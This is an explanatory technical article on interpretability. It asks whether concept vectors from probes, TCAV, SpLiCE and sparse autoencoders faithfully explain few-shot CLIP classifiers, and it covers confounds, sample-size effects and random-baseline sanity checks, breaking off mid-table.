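# Can the concepts a few-shot model attaches to its classes be trusted as explanations?

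## What does it mean for a model to attach a concept to a class?

Few-shot adaptation means fitting a pretrained model to new classes with a handful of labelled examples per class, often between 1 and 16. The pretrained part, called an encoder, has already learned from a very large collection of images or text to turn an input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In the simplest setting the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and adaptation only determines which vectors count as a zebra or as a particular make of car. Some methods also report which human concepts a class depends on, so a user might learn that a classifier's "zebra" class depends on stripes. Such reports are easy to produce, but they can mean several different things, and whether to believe one depends on which meaning is intended.

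### How a class gets its score

The usual example is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training batch held N images and their N texts. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones, so a photo of a dog ended up near the words "a photo of a dog" in a shared space.

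Classification then becomes a comparison of vectors. Let $f$ be the vector of an image and $w_i$ the class embedding, the vector that stands for class $i$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w_i, f) = \frac{w_i \cdot f}{\|w_i\|\,\|f\|}$$

and a softmax turns the similarities for all classes into probabilities:

$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates classes with similar cosines. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with "zebra" and 0.25 with "horse", and there are no other classes. At $\tau$ = 0.07, where Radford and colleagues started training, the model gives zebra a probability of 67%. At 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, the probability is 99.3%. A small shift in a class embedding can therefore settle the prediction.

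With no examples, $w_i$ is the text encoder's output for a phrase like "a photo of a zebra". The way to use examples that takes the least compute is to average each class's image vectors and use the result as the class embedding. A linear layer learns one weight vector per class, fitted to tell the classes apart. Prompt learning trains a few input vectors that replace the words "a photo of a", while all the model's weights stay frozen. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 16 such vectors of 512 numbers each by default, and with 16 images per class it gained around 15% on average over hand-written prompts. Fine-tuning updates the network's weights, so it can change every image's vector as well as the class embeddings. A large language model can classify a new item from labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, but then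 there is no separate class embedding to inspect.

### Four ways to find a concept vector

The numbers in a class embedding aren't labelled with what they represent. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of an embedding that goes from (0.30, 0.20, …) to (0.29, 0.21, …) during prompt learning. The coordinates alone don't show what this change means. Researchers therefore look for concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations (the values a layer outputs for a given input) that they take to represent a human concept.

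The oldest of the four methods uses a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to detect a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run photos of striped things and random photos through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector for "striped". Thirty images from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Yonatan Belinkov's review of the method, notes that a probe's performance depends on the kind of probe and the data used to train it, as well as on the model. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), concept activation vectors can also be inconsistent from one layer to the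 next, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

With CLIP, one can obtain a concept vector without labelled images by feeding a word such as "striped" to the text encoder. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a dictionary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and writes each image vector as a weighted sum of a few of their vectors, typically 10 to 30, with no negative weights. This assumes that concepts add up inside CLIP, which is roughly true. When Bhalla and colleagues pasted two images into one, the vector of the composite lay near the average of the two separate vectors, with a cosine of about 0.76 between the best-fitting mixture and the composite's actual vector. Image vectors and text vectors occupy different cones of the shared space, so SpLiCE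 subtracts the average image vector from the images and the average word vector from the words before fitting the weights. *TextCAVs* (2024) extends the idea to vision models that have no text encoder by training a linear layer to link their features to CLIP's.

A different approach starts without any concepts in mind. Take the activations of $n$ inputs, stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$, and look for two smaller-purpose matrices whose product comes close to it:

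$$A \approx ZD$$

Each row of $D$ is a candidate concept vector, and each row of $Z$ holds the amounts of those concepts in one input. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that a whole line of methods solves this one problem under different constraints. A method called ACE assigns each activation to exactly one concept, which amounts to clustering, while CRAFT forbids negative numbers in both matrices. The trouble is that a good fit does not single out a dictionary. For any invertible matrix $M$,

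$$ZD = (ZM^{-1})(MD)$$

so $MD$ is another dictionary with exactly the same product. The constraints exclude most choices of $M$. They don't exclude enough of them.

Sparse autoencoders, the fourth route, belong to the same mathematical family, but they learn a reusable encoder along with the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $z$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions:

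$$\mathrm{SAE}(z) = W_D^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} z)$$

The encoder matrix $W_E$ produces one number per dictionary entry, the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder matrix $W_D$ adds up the entries' directions, each weighted by its number. Training minimises the squared error between $z$ and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the sum of these numbers. The penalty pushes most of them to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) expanded CLIP activations of 768 numbers into 49,152 entries this way. To find out what an entry stands for, they looked at the images that activate it most. One entry responded to dogs' noses and another to the printed word MILK, but they could not interpret many of the rarely active entries. Rocchi and colleagues add that small changes in the sparsity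 setting, the dictionary size or the starting point can give a very different dictionary with a similar reconstruction error.

When a concept vector comes from a probe or a word, someone has named the concept first. Factorisation and sparse autoencoders produce the vector first, and a person names it afterwards.

### How strongly a class responds to a concept

With a concept vector in hand, one can ask how the score of a class responds to it. Let $a$ be the activation at some layer, $h_k(a)$ the score for class $k$ that the rest of the network computes from it, and $v_C$ the concept vector scaled to length one. Kim and colleagues define the concept sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ as the gradient of the score along the concept vector:

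$$S_{C,k} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v_C$$

In words, it is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activation moves a tiny step in the "striped" direction. (They also derive a testing score for a whole class, which keeps only the sign of this number.)

If the score is linear, $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a$, the gradient is $w_k$ and the sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v_C$ for every input alike. CLIP's cosine is a little less tidy. For an image vector $f$ and a class embedding $w$, both of length one, the cosine changes at the rate

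$$w \cdot v_C - \cos(w, f)\,(f \cdot v_C)$$

and the subtraction is there because cosine ignores length: pushing $f$ further in the direction it already points changes nothing. So in CLIP the sensitivity of a class to a concept varies from image to image, even with a fixed class embedding.

### A zebra on sand

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the activations hold only two numbers, $s$ for stripes and $g$ for grass, each 0 or 1. Someone adapts the model with a few photos of zebras, all standing on grass, and the learned zebra score is $0.2s + 1.0g$.

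| Input | Stripes | Grass | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Zebra on sand | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Horse on grass | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

A probe for stripes, trained on a varied set of images, recovers $s$ perfectly and returns the vector (1, 0). The horse on grass still scores five times as high as the zebra on sand, but almost anyone would accept "stripes" as the explanation for the zebra class, given a flawless probe. Concept sensitivity is 0.2 for stripes and 1.0 for grass, which exposes the problem, but only to someone who thinks to test grass and compares the sizes of the two values, since both are positive.

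The probe can also go wrong. Suppose its "striped" photos were mostly zebras on grassland and its other photos showed neither stripes nor grass. Then $s$ and $g$ rise and fall together in its training data, and it may well learn the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The sensitivity of the zebra class to this "stripes" vector is $1.2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.85. Five sixths of that sensitivity comes from grass, even though it looks like strong evidence that stripes drive the prediction.

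Attaching "stripes" to "zebra" can mean any of three things. It can mean that the concept is readable, so one can recover it from the activations. It can mean that the vector is correctly labelled, so it tracks stripes and not something that tends to accompany them. Or it can mean that the concept is used, so the prediction depends on it. With the good probe, stripes are readable and correctly labelled but hardly used, while with the bad probe the vector is mislabelled.

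### Do the claims come apart in real models?

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether a probe can score well on a concept without having learned it. They trained an ordinary probe on the activations of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to detect a concept such as "horse". They then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples. The second probe never had a horse in its training data. On real examples of the concept, such probes averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

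The vectors of the two probes also had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that only accompany the concept. That may be a bit too strong, because the first probe selected the images that trained the second, so the second was bound to inherit part of its direction. A false positive for "horse" may also well be a cow, which shares a good deal with a horse. Still, the result shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a probe's label is right, since a probe can do nearly as well without a single example of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also remark that researchers scrutinise the vectors that unsupervised methods find but rarely question the ones they trained a probe to find, even though confirmation bias is a risk with those.

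*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons why a probe may accurately read a concept from a model even if the concept doesn't affect the model's output. The probe may have detected a correlate of the concept, later layers may never use the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested a case close to the zebra one using skin-cancer images. They trained a classifier on images without inserting any microscope artefact, then examined it with test sets in which they had added the artefact to some of the melanoma images. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma in the test sets rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact rose to 12% of the total over 18 candidate concepts and classes. Scores from concept activation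 vectors stayed high throughout. The model never changed, so the rising probe score reflected the test data. Their method, which divides a layer's variance among all the candidates at once, assigned the artefact under 1% in the last two layers. Although a model trained without the artefact cannot have learned it as a shortcut, an unfamiliar shape in an image might still disturb its output.

Changing the activations directly avoids that doubt. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that carries one vector for each patch of the image, to count black shapes. They then copied a patch's activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations had no effect. In the middle layers,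 the probes did poorly, but copying the activations of a single patch from a two-shape image could change the answer from 1 to 2. So a probe's success or failure doesn't establish whether the model uses the information. The experiment used one model and 20 pairs of synthetic images, which is enough to show that both mismatches exist but not how common they are.

A probe can still be useful even if the model doesn't use everything the probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing the dictionary entries that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe had picked up some of what the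 model used and much that it didn't, and the two could not be told apart from the probe's weights alone.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar condition from philosophy, proposed by Harding in 2023. Under this proposal, a pattern of activations represents a feature only if, among other things, the system uses the information the pattern carries to perform its task. The paper objects that this ties every representation to a particular task and so makes the account less general. That may be a fair objection for representation more broadly, but the tie is useful for a few-shot classifier, because grass can strongly affect the score for "zebra" without affecting the score for "fire engine".

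### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it identifies what the prediction depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that many authors conflate the two. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model made the prediction. This may be worse than having no explanation. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They apply the same standard to models designed to be interpretable, so their warning covers concept bottlenecks, which are classifiers that must predict from a layer of named concept scores.

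Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, and the zebra example supports this. "Stripes" is not a false explanation of the zebra's score, but how much of the score it accounts for varies from one sixth when the zebra is on grass to all of it when the zebra is on sand.

Authors use "faithful" for two of the three claims. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe a vector as "faithfully representing its target concept", they mean that it is correctly labelled. Their other term for this, concept alignment, is clearer. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call an explanation faithful when it represents the model's internal computation, which is a claim about what the model uses. A high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the other. For example, the good stripes vector has perfect concept alignment but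 explains the zebra score poorly. A vector along (0.2, 1.0) would reproduce every zebra score exactly, but "stripes" would still be the wrong label for it.

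## How well can a few examples pin down which feature was learned?

A few-shot model learns a new class from only a handful of labelled photos, and a researcher has a limited set of photos from which to estimate the concept vector that should explain that class. Both shortages make an explanation unreliable, but they need different solutions. More photos of the same kind will make the concept vector more stable, but may not help determine which feature the class depends on.

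### When class and background always occur together

In the zebra example, every training photo of a zebra had both stripes and grass. Suppose the photos of other classes had neither, so that $s = g$ in every photo. A score $as + bg$ then equals $(a+b)s$, and the weights (0.2, 1.0), (1.0, 0.2) and (1.2, 0) all fit the data equally well. The two features are confounded, meaning that they vary together and we can't tell from the photos which of them matters. Adding a thousand more photos of zebras on grass wouldn't help, because $s = g$ in those too.

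When the examples can't distinguish two features, how much the model relies on each often depends on how strongly the pretrained encoder responds to it. Suppose stripes add a component of length $\ell_s$ to the activations and grass adds a perpendicular one of length $\ell_g$. Averaging the zebra photos gives a class embedding with components $(\ell_s, \ell_g)$. Gradient descent on a linear score, starting from zero, gives a multiple of the same vector because each update adds a multiple of the inputs. The two features then contribute to the zebra score in the ratio $\ell_s^2 : \ell_g^2$. If the encoder responds twice as strongly to grass as to stripes, grass supplies four fifths of the score.

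Most real confounds have exceptions. If four in five zebra photos show grass, the chance that K randomly chosen ones all show it is $0.8^K$, which is 80% for one photo, 41% for four and 3% for sixteen. Extra examples therefore help distinguish zebras from grass, but a class embedding that averages the examples still keeps about 80% of the grass component.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, measured how much backgrounds matter in few-shot image classification. They took part of miniImageNet, a standard collection of small photos, and cropped each photo by hand to the rectangle around its object. Their networks trained on one set of classes and then had to tell apart five new ones. Cropping the photos of the new classes raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% with one example per class, and from 80.2% to 82.9% with five. The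 second gain is smaller in percentage points, but cropping removed 13% of the errors with five examples, compared with 11% with one, so backgrounds still hurt accuracy with five examples. Earlier work had found that backgrounds help in ordinary classification, where the training and test classes are the same.

The first round of training had also taught the networks to use backgrounds. In a smaller experiment with five examples per class, networks trained on cropped photos reached 68.7% accuracy on cropped test photos, compared with 66.8% for networks trained on the originals. The networks trained on cropped photos did slightly worse on uncropped test photos, 60.9% against 62.7%, perhaps because they had never trained on cluttered scenes. But cropping also enlarges the object, which probably matters in images only 84 pixels wide, so some of the gain on cropped photos may not come from avoiding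 shortcuts.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 versions of CLIP, similarly notes that a drop in accuracy need not mean that a model relies on the background, since the model may be confusing similar classes. A better test keeps the same backgrounds but changes which classes they appear with. *SpurAudio* (2026) does this for few-shot sound classification. In its harder tasks, the recording to classify more often shares its background with labelled examples of a different class. Accuracy falls with each increase in this overlap, both with one example per class and with five. *SpurAudio* interprets the trend as growing reliance on background, but constant reliance could also produce it, because the background more often matches the wrong class in the harder tasks.

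CLIP has an advantage here because its class embedding can start from the word "zebra", which the text encoder learned from far more than 16 captions. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers. It also found more than 220 failures across ImageNet classes, some caused by such correlations and others by ambiguous words like "crane". Adaptation can reduce CLIP's advantage. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) argues that prompt learning from class labels alone may pull the text embeddings away from their original directions, because a name like "forest" gives few cues about which visual features to look for. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar concern, that a tuned CLIP may rely on background or gender.

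### A probe can fit almost any labels

The shortage of examples for the concept vector begins with a fact of linear algebra. Stack the activations of $n$ examples as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, and let $y$ be any list of $n$ labels, each +1 or −1. If no row is a combination of the others, which requires $n \le d$, the equation

$$Xv = y$$

has a solution, and that $v$ separates the examples perfectly. The labels can come from coin tosses. The solution isn't unique either when $n < d$: adding any vector perpendicular to all the training activations leaves every training prediction unchanged, and there are $d - n$ independent vectors of that kind.

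In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict, from a language model's activations, whether its written reasoning would acknowledge the hint. The activations had 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, and the training sets had about 260 to 1,100 examples. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was always 1.00 on the training data. On new questions, it was 0.61 to 0.70 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and 0.71 to 0.98 for the broader MMLU set. The training scores therefore couldn't be used to tell which probes had learned something that held on new questions.

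Even 0.61 flatters the weakest probe. Nguyen and colleagues trained one probe per layer and reported the layer that did best on the test questions, which they acknowledge makes the figure optimistic. A rough calculation shows by how much. With 137 test questions, half of them positive, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 30 independent useless probes would reach about 0.60 by luck. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, which makes the real inflation smaller, but it can't be ignored. (They used the probes only to choose a layer, and built the steering vectors, which they added to the activations to change the model's behaviour, in other ways.)

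Vision models show the same pattern. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 concepts, using 50 photos with each concept and 50 without, and the probes separated the training photos perfectly for every concept. When the training data can be separated perfectly and large weights aren't penalised, logistic regression has no best solution, because scaling the weights up always improves the fit slightly. The learned direction then depends partly on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Two common optimisers gave noticeably different vectors.

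### How close is an estimated vector to the true one?

The simplest concept vector is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean of the others, and for this one can work out the expected error. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two means, with length $D$. Suppose each activation is its group's mean plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, and that there are K examples in each group. Averaging K examples divides the noise variance by K, and subtracting two averages adds their variances, so

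$$\hat v = \delta + \varepsilon$$

where each coordinate of $\varepsilon$ has variance $2\sigma^2/K$. The noise is as likely to point along $\delta$ as against it, so $\hat v \cdot \delta$ is $D^2$ on average. The squared length of $\hat v$ is $D^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/K$ on average. Dividing the first by the product of the two lengths gives, to a good approximation when $d$ is large,

$$\cos(\hat v, \delta) \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/K}}$$

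To see how well such a vector classifies new examples, project them onto it. The two groups' centres then lie $D\cos(\hat v,\delta)$ apart, with a spread of $\sigma$ around each. With the threshold halfway between them, the accuracy is $\Phi(D\cos(\hat v,\delta)/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d$ = 512, $\sigma$ = 1 and $D$ = 8:

| Examples per group (K) | Cosine with the true vector | Accuracy on new examples |
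|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.71 | 99.8% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 99.98% |
| 256 | 0.97 | 99.99% |

With 16 examples per group, the vector makes almost no mistakes on new data but is still 45 degrees away from the true direction, because half of its squared length is noise. The noise hardly hurts classification because it is spread over hundreds of directions in which the groups don't differ, but it distorts any concept sensitivity computed from the vector. So high accuracy on new examples isn't enough to show that a vector points in the right direction.

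These figures assume that the examples are independent, so sixteen frames from one video don't count as sixteen examples. They also assume that the noise is equally large in every direction and in both groups. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and then the variance of the two groups, summed over all dimensions, replaces $2\sigma^2 d$. If a few directions dominate that sum, the cosine can differ a lot from one sample to the next, and the error may lie along something meaningful, such as lighting. The formula also describes a difference of means, and a fitted classifier can do better or worse. For fixed $D$ and $\sigma$, the number of examples needed for a given cosine is proportional to $d$. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.71 would take 128 examples per group.

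The formula also takes for granted that $\delta$ is the concept. Suppose the "striped" photos all show grass and the others don't, so that the true difference is a stripes part of length $D_s$ plus a perpendicular grass part of length $D_g$. The cosine with the stripes direction becomes

$$\frac{D_s}{\sqrt{D_s^2 + D_g^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/K}}$$

Adding examples shrinks only the last term. With both lengths equal to 8, the cosine is 0.58 at K = 16 and 0.70 at K = 256, and it stays below 0.71 however large K gets.

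Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much ordinary probes depend on what appears alongside a concept by replacing the backgrounds of their test photos with random images that did not contain the concept. The probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%. The accuracy of vectors computed from differences of means fell from 80% to 54%. Probes trained on outlines of the objects started lower but lost less, falling from 63% to 59%.

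Part of the drop may come from the pasted images, which look unlike anything the network has seen. The probes also kept their old thresholds, so a shift in all the scores would lower accuracy even if photos with the concept still scored higher than the rest. The probes may therefore have learned more about their concepts than the drop suggests, but their accuracy on ordinary photos clearly depended a lot on the backgrounds. The effect of training-set size supports this. Between 10 and 250 examples per group, fitted classifiers kept improving, while differences of means were accurate early and then stopped improving. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' explanation is that one counterexample among a hundred photos barely changes an average.

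### Does the vector come out the same twice?

Repeating the estimate with new photos gives a somewhat different vector. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove for several fitting methods that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random photos contrasted with the concept photos. They find the same pattern in experiments on images, text, tables and mixed data. They keep the concept photos fixed because labelled photos are scarce (about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used image collection), while random ones are easy to get.

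That choice limits what we can conclude from a low variance. With K concept photos and N random ones, the noise term in the formula above is $\sigma^2 d(1/K + 1/N)$, and unlimited random photos would remove only the $1/N$ part. With 16 fixed concept photos and the same numbers as before, repeated runs would agree almost perfectly on a vector whose cosine with the true one is 0.82, because they all share the error from the same 16 photos. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the concept photos as random too, which is closer to the question a user has.

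Even when the concept vector is stable, the testing score can vary between runs. Kim and colleagues define this score as the share of a class's inputs with a positive concept sensitivity. When the class score is linear, all inputs have the same sensitivity, so the testing score can only be 0 or 1. If the concept has no effect on the class, the true sensitivity is zero and the estimate consists only of error, which is positive about half the time. More examples make the error smaller, but it can still be positive or negative, so one run can give 0 and the next 1. This variation is usually less extreme in deeper networks. Wenkmann and Garreau describe users who get 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in another.

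Kim and colleagues recommended what is now the usual answer: split the examples into batches, compute a vector and a testing score for each, and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that this makes every vector noisier. In the example above, splitting 256 examples per group into 16 batches lowers the cosine of each vector from 0.97 to 0.71. They instead compute one vector from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no vote for each input with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. An input with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half, instead of as a yes or no decided by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, one choice of $\alpha$ turns the vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. That probability doesn't measure how large the sensitivity is, so with enough data,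 a class that depends very slightly on stripes would still score close to 1.

### Remedies

A probe should at least be tested on held-out data. This detects a probe that has only memorised its training labels, as long as the layer was chosen using data separate from the final test set.

Resampling shows how much of a vector is noise. Under the assumptions above, two vectors from separate samples of K examples per group have an expected cosine of about

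$$\frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2\sigma^2 d/K}$$

which is the square of each vector's cosine with the true difference. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true one. Agreement that low is still far beyond chance, since the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or at most 0.02 in the models that Nguyen and colleagues used. The resamples should include new concept photos as well as new random ones, and the vector one finally uses can still draw on all the examples.

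Neither remedy detects a confound that is present in all the data. That requires examples in which one feature appears without the other. If grass appears in exactly half of the striped photos and half of the others, it cancels out of the difference of means. With sixteen such photos per group, the difference has a cosine of 0.71 with the stripes direction. The confounded set only approaches that value as the number of photos grows without limit. The practical benefit varies. Luo and colleagues mixed cropped and original photos during the first round of training, which raised five-example accuracy on uncropped photos from 52.7% to 59.2% for one type of network and from 62.7% to 62.9% for another.

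Methods that avoid collecting new examples have to rely on assumptions instead. Luo and colleagues also built a system that finds patches shared by a class's photos and treats them as the object. It reached 85.2% with five examples per class, compared with 82.8% for averaging random crops. But if every zebra stands on grass, the system could treat the grass as part of the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to clean a probe's vector by subtracting the part it shares with a probe trained only on false positives. For "car", this visibly reduced the response to vegetation and roads. But at the typical overlap between such pairs of probes, the subtraction removes about 38% of the vector's squared length, and some of that may belong to the concept.

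Jiang and colleagues use CLIP's own zero-shot predictions to guess the background or other spurious attribute of each training photo, then adjust the training weights of the resulting groups. This avoids labelling backgrounds by hand, and it can help when a few photos don't have the attribute that usually appears with their class. But if every zebra in a 16-photo training set stands on grass, the group "zebra on sand" is empty, so reweighting can't help and someone has to find or make a photo for that group.

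## Would random concepts explain the model just as well?

Fresh photos and resampling can show that a concept vector is stable, but a meaningless vector can be stable too. A negative control checks for this by running the explanation method on something meaningless, where it should fail. Suppose a method gives "stripes" a score of 0.9 for the zebra class. If it also gives 0.9 to a "concept" made of random photos, the first score is no evidence for stripes. If random concepts almost never reach 0.9, the score is evidence of something, but what it supports depends on which part of the experiment the control made meaningless. A control can randomise the concept vector, the network's weights or the class labels, or swap the photos that define the concepts.

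An early example concerns saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a prediction. According to Kim and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that maps from networks with random weights resembled those from trained networks. If a map stays the same when random weights replace the learned ones, it can't be showing what the network learned. Kim and colleagues included a control in their own method for concept vectors.

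### Random concept vectors

Kim and colleagues call their method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive concept sensitivity. Any two sets of photos yield a concept vector, even two random sets, so a score by itself means little. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photos, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* describes a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors that separate one random set from another. The average score of these random vectors is often very close to 0.5.

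That average can be misleading for few-shot classifiers, which often consist of a linear layer on frozen features. With such a classifier, every image has the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v_C$, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Random directions still average 0.5, but each has an even chance of getting a perfect 1.

CLIP's cosine behaves almost like a linear function. Suppose two photos have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with the class embedding $w$. The gradient for photo $f_i$ is $w - 0.3f_i$, so the two gradients have a cosine of 0.98. A random direction then gives both photos the same sign of sensitivity 94% of the time, so most random directions will score close to 0 or 1.

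On a linear layer, the repeated runs often won't catch this, because every run uses the same concept photos. Suppose the "concept" is K random photos, and each run takes the difference of means between them and K new random photos. Let $z$ be the error of the fixed set's average along $w_k$, in standard deviations. A run scores 1 if $z$ exceeds the corresponding error of the new photos, which has probability $\Phi(z)$. Since $z$ is itself normally distributed, $\Phi(z)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the t-test counts any average more than about 0.04 from 0.5 as significant, so about nine in ten meaningless concepts would pass, and more runs would increase that share.

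The problem should be smaller in deeper networks, but *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) also found that the t-test underestimates how much random vectors vary. It proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the examples and trains a new vector after each shuffle. The real concept then has to stand out from these fake ones. With 500 shuffles, the test gave no false positives among the concepts the paper considers. On a linear layer, it also helps to use the size of the sensitivity instead of its sign. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept explanations, describes such a score, the average sensitivity over a class's images.

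A concept that passes such a test affects the class score more than noise would, but its label may still be wrong. The stripes probe in the zebra example that mixed stripes with grass would pass easily. If a concept fails, the class may not depend on it, or the vector may be too noisy to show whether it does, a real possibility with 16 photos.

A random baseline can also be part of the score. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses features from a separate vision model to measure whether a concept marks similar things in different images, then subtracts the result for a concept that marks random parts of each image. Without this subtraction, a method that looks for concepts within one class at a time would have an unfair advantage, because even random parts of two zebra photos tend to look alike.

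### A network with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models and sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each entry from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked words in other texts activated the entry.

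In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector in place of every input word, and the descriptions then did little better than chance. So the test can give a low score, but it often doesn't do so for a network that has learned nothing.

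A likely reason is that text already has the structure that a sparse autoencoder looks for. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary $D$, so that $x = Dz + \text{noise}$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

The same few causes are still present with a new dictionary $WD$, so an entry can respond to a single word without any training. Heap and colleagues found that entries from the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer, while entries from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. They leave open whether sparse autoencoders find anything that training produced, and claim only that good average scores for descriptions don't show that they do.

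Some measures do pass this control. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the derivatives that link dictionary entries before a computation to entries after it. Far more of these derivatives were close to zero in trained models than in randomised ones. This suggests that the measure reflects something the model learned, but it doesn't show that the entries' names are correct.

Randomising a few-shot classifier's encoder tests whether an explanation depends on pretraining, but an explanation can pass that test without depending on the new examples. To test whether the examples matter, one should keep the encoder and replace only what adaptation changed, such as the class embeddings or the learned prompt.

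### A random dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model intact and randomised the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they let each direction move, but only as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder, so that chance largely decided which inputs activated an entry. These are results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B:

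| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
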